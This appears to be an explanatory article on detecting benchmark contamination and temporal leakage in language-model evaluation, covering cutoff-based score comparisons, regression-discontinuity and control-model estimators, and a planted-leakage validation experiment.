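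They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, removing five terms from each. With a language model grading the answers, three of the eight models now scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. With 2,000 blanks, the difference between the two periods has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these drops means much by itself. Three older models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier set of mathematics papers.

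The researchers also had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve them. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown a drop on the original problems but showed no clear drop on the reworded ones.

This last result supports the view that memorisation caused LiveCodeBench's drop. If the later problems had just been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewording. A model that relied on recognising the text would lose its advantage on the earlier problems, and the drop would disappear. Rewording might also have made the later problems easier than the earlier ones, but there is no obvious reason it should.

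A third set contains multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia's record of current events and is the closest to open-domain question answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after the cutoff.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

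Rewording made each result more favourable to the later questions, but about two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's drop remained, probably because its training data covered the earlier events but not the later ones.

To find out why wording matters, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one training document z had slightly more weight:

I(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

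L is the model's loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest), and H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. In practice, researchers have to approximate H. The score is large when training on the document would move the parameters in a direction that affects the test answer.

One test mixed 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct with other training documents to make a set of 10,000. Each paper had one fill-in-the-blank question and one question written by a language model. The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the model-written ones. It was among the top three for 100% and 25%, respectively.

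Forty papers are enough to show that the difference is real. The first figure is 31 of the 40 papers (95% interval roughly 62% to 88%), and the second is 7 (roughly 9% to 32%). But both figures come from one fairly small model and one kind of document, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The result also doesn't prove that the model was remembering the paper. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, and this shared wording could produce a high influence score by itself. Repeating the calculation with papers that OLMo had never trained on would show how much of the effect is due to wording alone.

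*Test of Time* therefore mainly warns against assuming that a benchmark is clean because scores don't drop. The 40 papers were certainly in the training data, yet scores on rewritten questions don't drop at the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues say they don't take the absence of a drop as proof that a benchmark is clean.

### A drop where nothing could have leaked

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found the opposite error, in which scores drop without contamination. They studied forecasting, where researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting for new ones. If the training data include the outcome, the model can recall it instead of predicting it. Zhang and Stadie call the resulting gain in scores "leakage".

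Their 1,646 yes-or-no questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For a forecast P and an outcome Y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the Brier score is the squared error (P − Y)². They measured how far each model improved on the crowd's forecast c for the same question:

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

For each of five leading models, one study kept only questions resolved at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff. It split those questions at the middle date, as if that were the cutoff, and compared scores on the two halves. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A researcher who assumed that a drop meant contamination would have wrongly flagged all four, since every question was resolved after the models' real cutoffs.

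The result depends on the stated cutoffs, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. Zhang and Stadie checked for this by limiting all five models to the same questions, from March to July 2026. The gaps then shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. If one developer had badly misstated its model's cutoff, that model's gap should have stayed large. The check also shows that the size of a gap depends on the length of the period the questions cover.

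Zhang and Stadie attribute the drops to recency. A gradual change in the kinds of questions on these sites could produce the same pattern, and comparing each forecast with the crowd's removes only part of that effect. Under either explanation, leakage is not the cause of the drops.

### Why scores alone cannot settle it

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of questions would solve the problem. Their argument uses errors, but it works the same way for accuracy. Let g be the time from the cutoff to the date of a question, so that g is negative for earlier questions. The score a researcher observes is

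a(g) = h(g) + L(g)

where h is the honest score, which the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone, and L is leakage. After the cutoff L is zero, so the observed score is the honest one. Before it, the researcher sees only the sum.

The model that scored 70% on questions from before the cutoff and 58% on later ones might have scored 70% on the earlier questions even without leakage, if recency or a difference in difficulty explains the whole drop. It might also have scored only 58% on them, with leakage adding the other 12 points. The two results are consistent with any amount of leakage from zero to 70 points. Testing more questions would make the 70% more precise but would not show how much of it came from leakage. The extreme values are implausible, but a researcher can exclude them only by assuming something about the score without leakage that the data do not contain.

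Equal scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff don't prove that no test questions leaked into a model's training data. If a model scores 60% on both sets, there may be no leakage. But the earlier questions may also have been harder, and leakage may have raised the model's score on them from 52% to 60%.

Researchers still treat these comparisons differently. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were 0.05 to 0.26 more accurate on forecasting questions resolved before their cutoffs, and interprets this as contamination. It also ranks the models again using only the 94 clean questions out of 208. This is the sound use of dates, though 94 questions give only a rough ranking. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a difference of 0.016 for GPT-4.1, with an interval from −0.053 to 0.085. It draws no conclusion about contamination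 from this difference, because the two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

Some checks that found no drop were poorly suited to detecting one. *LongSocialBench* (2026) compares Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Models did not score consistently higher on the older set, but the two sets differ in much more than date. *LongSocialBench* acknowledges that the check can't rule out contamination.

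In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sudden fall in scores on 322 programming problems. For each year, they averaged a model's score over all problems from that year onwards, and found only gradual changes. But this kind of average smooths out a sudden fall. Suppose a model scores 60% on nine yearly sets of equal size and 30% on the tenth. The average is 57% for all ten years, 54% for the last five and 45% for the last two, so the full drop is visible only in the score for the final year alone.

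### A jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate leakage, each of which adds an assumption about the honest score. One is to look for a jump exactly at the cutoff, a method that economists call regression discontinuity. Recency and difficulty should change gradually from week to week, whereas memorised answers stop at the cutoff. The estimate is the score just before the cutoff minus the score just after it:

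J = a(just before) − a(just after)

In the running example, suppose the model's score declines steadily from 74% on the oldest questions to 66% at the cutoff, then from 61% just after it to 55% on the newest. The averages before and after the cutoff are still 70% and 58%, a gap of 12 points. Only 5 of those points come from the sudden drop at the cutoff, and the other 7 come from the gradual decline.

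The method requires an accurate cutoff, enough questions close to it, and no other sudden change at that date, such as a new source of questions. It measures leakage only at the cutoff. The drop there is smaller because training data contain the least text about the last weeks before the cutoff, and because some later outcomes are practically settled beforehand, as when polls leave no doubt about an election. A small drop therefore doesn't rule out more leakage on older questions.

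### A control model with an earlier cutoff

The other method compares the model under test, the target, with a control model whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. The control cannot have memorised any answers, so any drop in its score must have another cause. If the target's honest score would have dropped by the same amount, the rest of the target's drop is leakage:

leakage = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

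Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose the control scores 52% on the earlier questions and 45% on the later ones, a drop of 7 points. The target dropped by 12 points, so the estimated leakage is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Subtracting this from the target's 70% on the earlier questions gives a corrected score of 65%.

The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the target, since only the changes in their scores matter. But both models must answer the same questions, and the scores they would get without train-test overlap must change by the same amount. The table shows what happens when they don't, again with invented accuracies and with a 12-point drop for the target in each case.

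| Control | Before | After | Control's drop | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 52 | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Too weak | 12 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Loses accuracy faster than the target | 52 | 40 | 12 | 0 |

The weak control gets nearly everything wrong in both periods, so its accuracy can't fall much as the questions become harder or more recent. The calculation then wrongly counts most of the target's ordinary decline as leakage. If the control's knowledge goes out of date faster than the target's, the calculation hides real leakage instead.

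Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem by using GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training ended in 2021, as a control. The estimated leakage for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on their forecasting score was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither estimate differs reliably from zero. On LiveCodeBench, an old version of GPT-4 with a suitably early cutoff gave leakage estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points for GPT-4o. Zhang and Stadie rejected it as a control because its scores over time had a correlation of less than 0.4 with GPT-4o's.

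A control model that perfectly matches the target is probably impossible to find, because a question from one month before the target's cutoff may come from a year or more after the control's. Researchers can at least compare the two models' trends over a period that is new to both. They should also choose the control before looking at the result, as Zhang and Stadie did. Their control, GPT-5, still failed the trend check against Qwen3.5, though the mismatch should have raised their estimate.

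Both methods also need many questions. With 500 on each side of the cutoff, the 5-point estimate in the example has a standard error of about 4 points if the four scores are independent. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 9,500 questions on each side. The standard error should be smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions.

### Tests with planted leakage and with real models

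To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens. They added news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, up to 64 per question. Both copies' documents gave the background, but only one copy's stated the outcomes, so only that copy could learn the answers.

At the artificial cutoff, the model copy with the answers had a jump of 0.052 and the other a jump of 0.012. The method put the leakage at the right date but overstated its size, since the true average gain per question was 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no" in general. That did little harm on the earlier questions but hurt its performance on the later ones, where "yes" was more common. The jump therefore measures the whole effect of contamination on the score at the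 cutoff, including worse performance on later questions.

The method confirmed part of the original LiveCodeBench finding. GPT-4o had a jump of 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at April 2024. Neither had a significant jump at the other dates tested. These estimates combine the two methods by subtracting the change in models with much later cutoffs. Those models may have memorised problems from both sides of the other models' cutoffs, but their scores shouldn't change there. In a further test, the estimate for GPT-5 was minus 12 points, which leakage can't explain. The control models improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption of equal change failed.

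On the forecasting questions, four recent models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs compared with control models. The smallest effects these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, so the tests could have missed leakage as large as the false signals of 0.044 to 0.061 described earlier.

GPT-5.5 was among those four, but Zhang and Stadie did find a jump of 0.078, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124, in a more sensitive comparison that used forecasts earlier OpenAI models had submitted before the outcomes were known. The estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and jumps at dates without a cutoff were as large as 0.048. This is fair evidence of some leakage, but the amount is uncertain.

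### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial leakage as a pull from the honest forecast H towards the outcome Y:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

The weight w is 0 if the model has learned nothing about the outcome and 1 if it knows it fully. The remaining error is (1 − w)(H − Y), so the Brier score falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². The gain is the difference:

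(H − Y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (H − Y)² × w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so half the leaked signal gives 75% of the full gain. Suppose an event happened and the model's forecast would have been 40% without the leak. The squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, reduces the error to 0.3² = 0.09. This is a reduction of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36, or 75%.

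The formula also implies that leakage matters most on questions the model would otherwise get badly wrong. In the planted-document experiment, the gain with 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula still overestimated the gain on the hardest fifth, apparently because the model made less use of the documents about those questions.

The 75% figure applies to squared errors, not to exact match. If a model would answer a factual question correctly with probability p, and otherwise recalls a memorised answer with probability w, memorisation raises its chance of success by w(1 − p). This gain is proportional to w, so halving w halves the gain.

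### Using these methods on factual questions

The jump method assumes that, without leakage, a system's score would not drop at its training cutoff. This assumption fails for factual questions about recent events, because a closed-book system's legitimate knowledge of the news also stops at the cutoff. Knowing the outcome always counts as leakage in forecasting, but in question answering the system may simply have learned the fact from news coverage in its training data. A control with an earlier cutoff has the same weakness, because it lacks the news that the target system legitimately learned between the two cutoffs.

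A better test would compare two groups of newly written questions about old facts, such as facts from before 2020, with one group published shortly before a model's cutoff and the other shortly after. The model has had the same opportunity to learn the facts behind both groups, so a drop in scores after the cutoff would suggest that it had seen the earlier questions themselves. Older paraphrases of the later questions may already be in the training data, which would make the drop too small, so researchers would have to search for them first.
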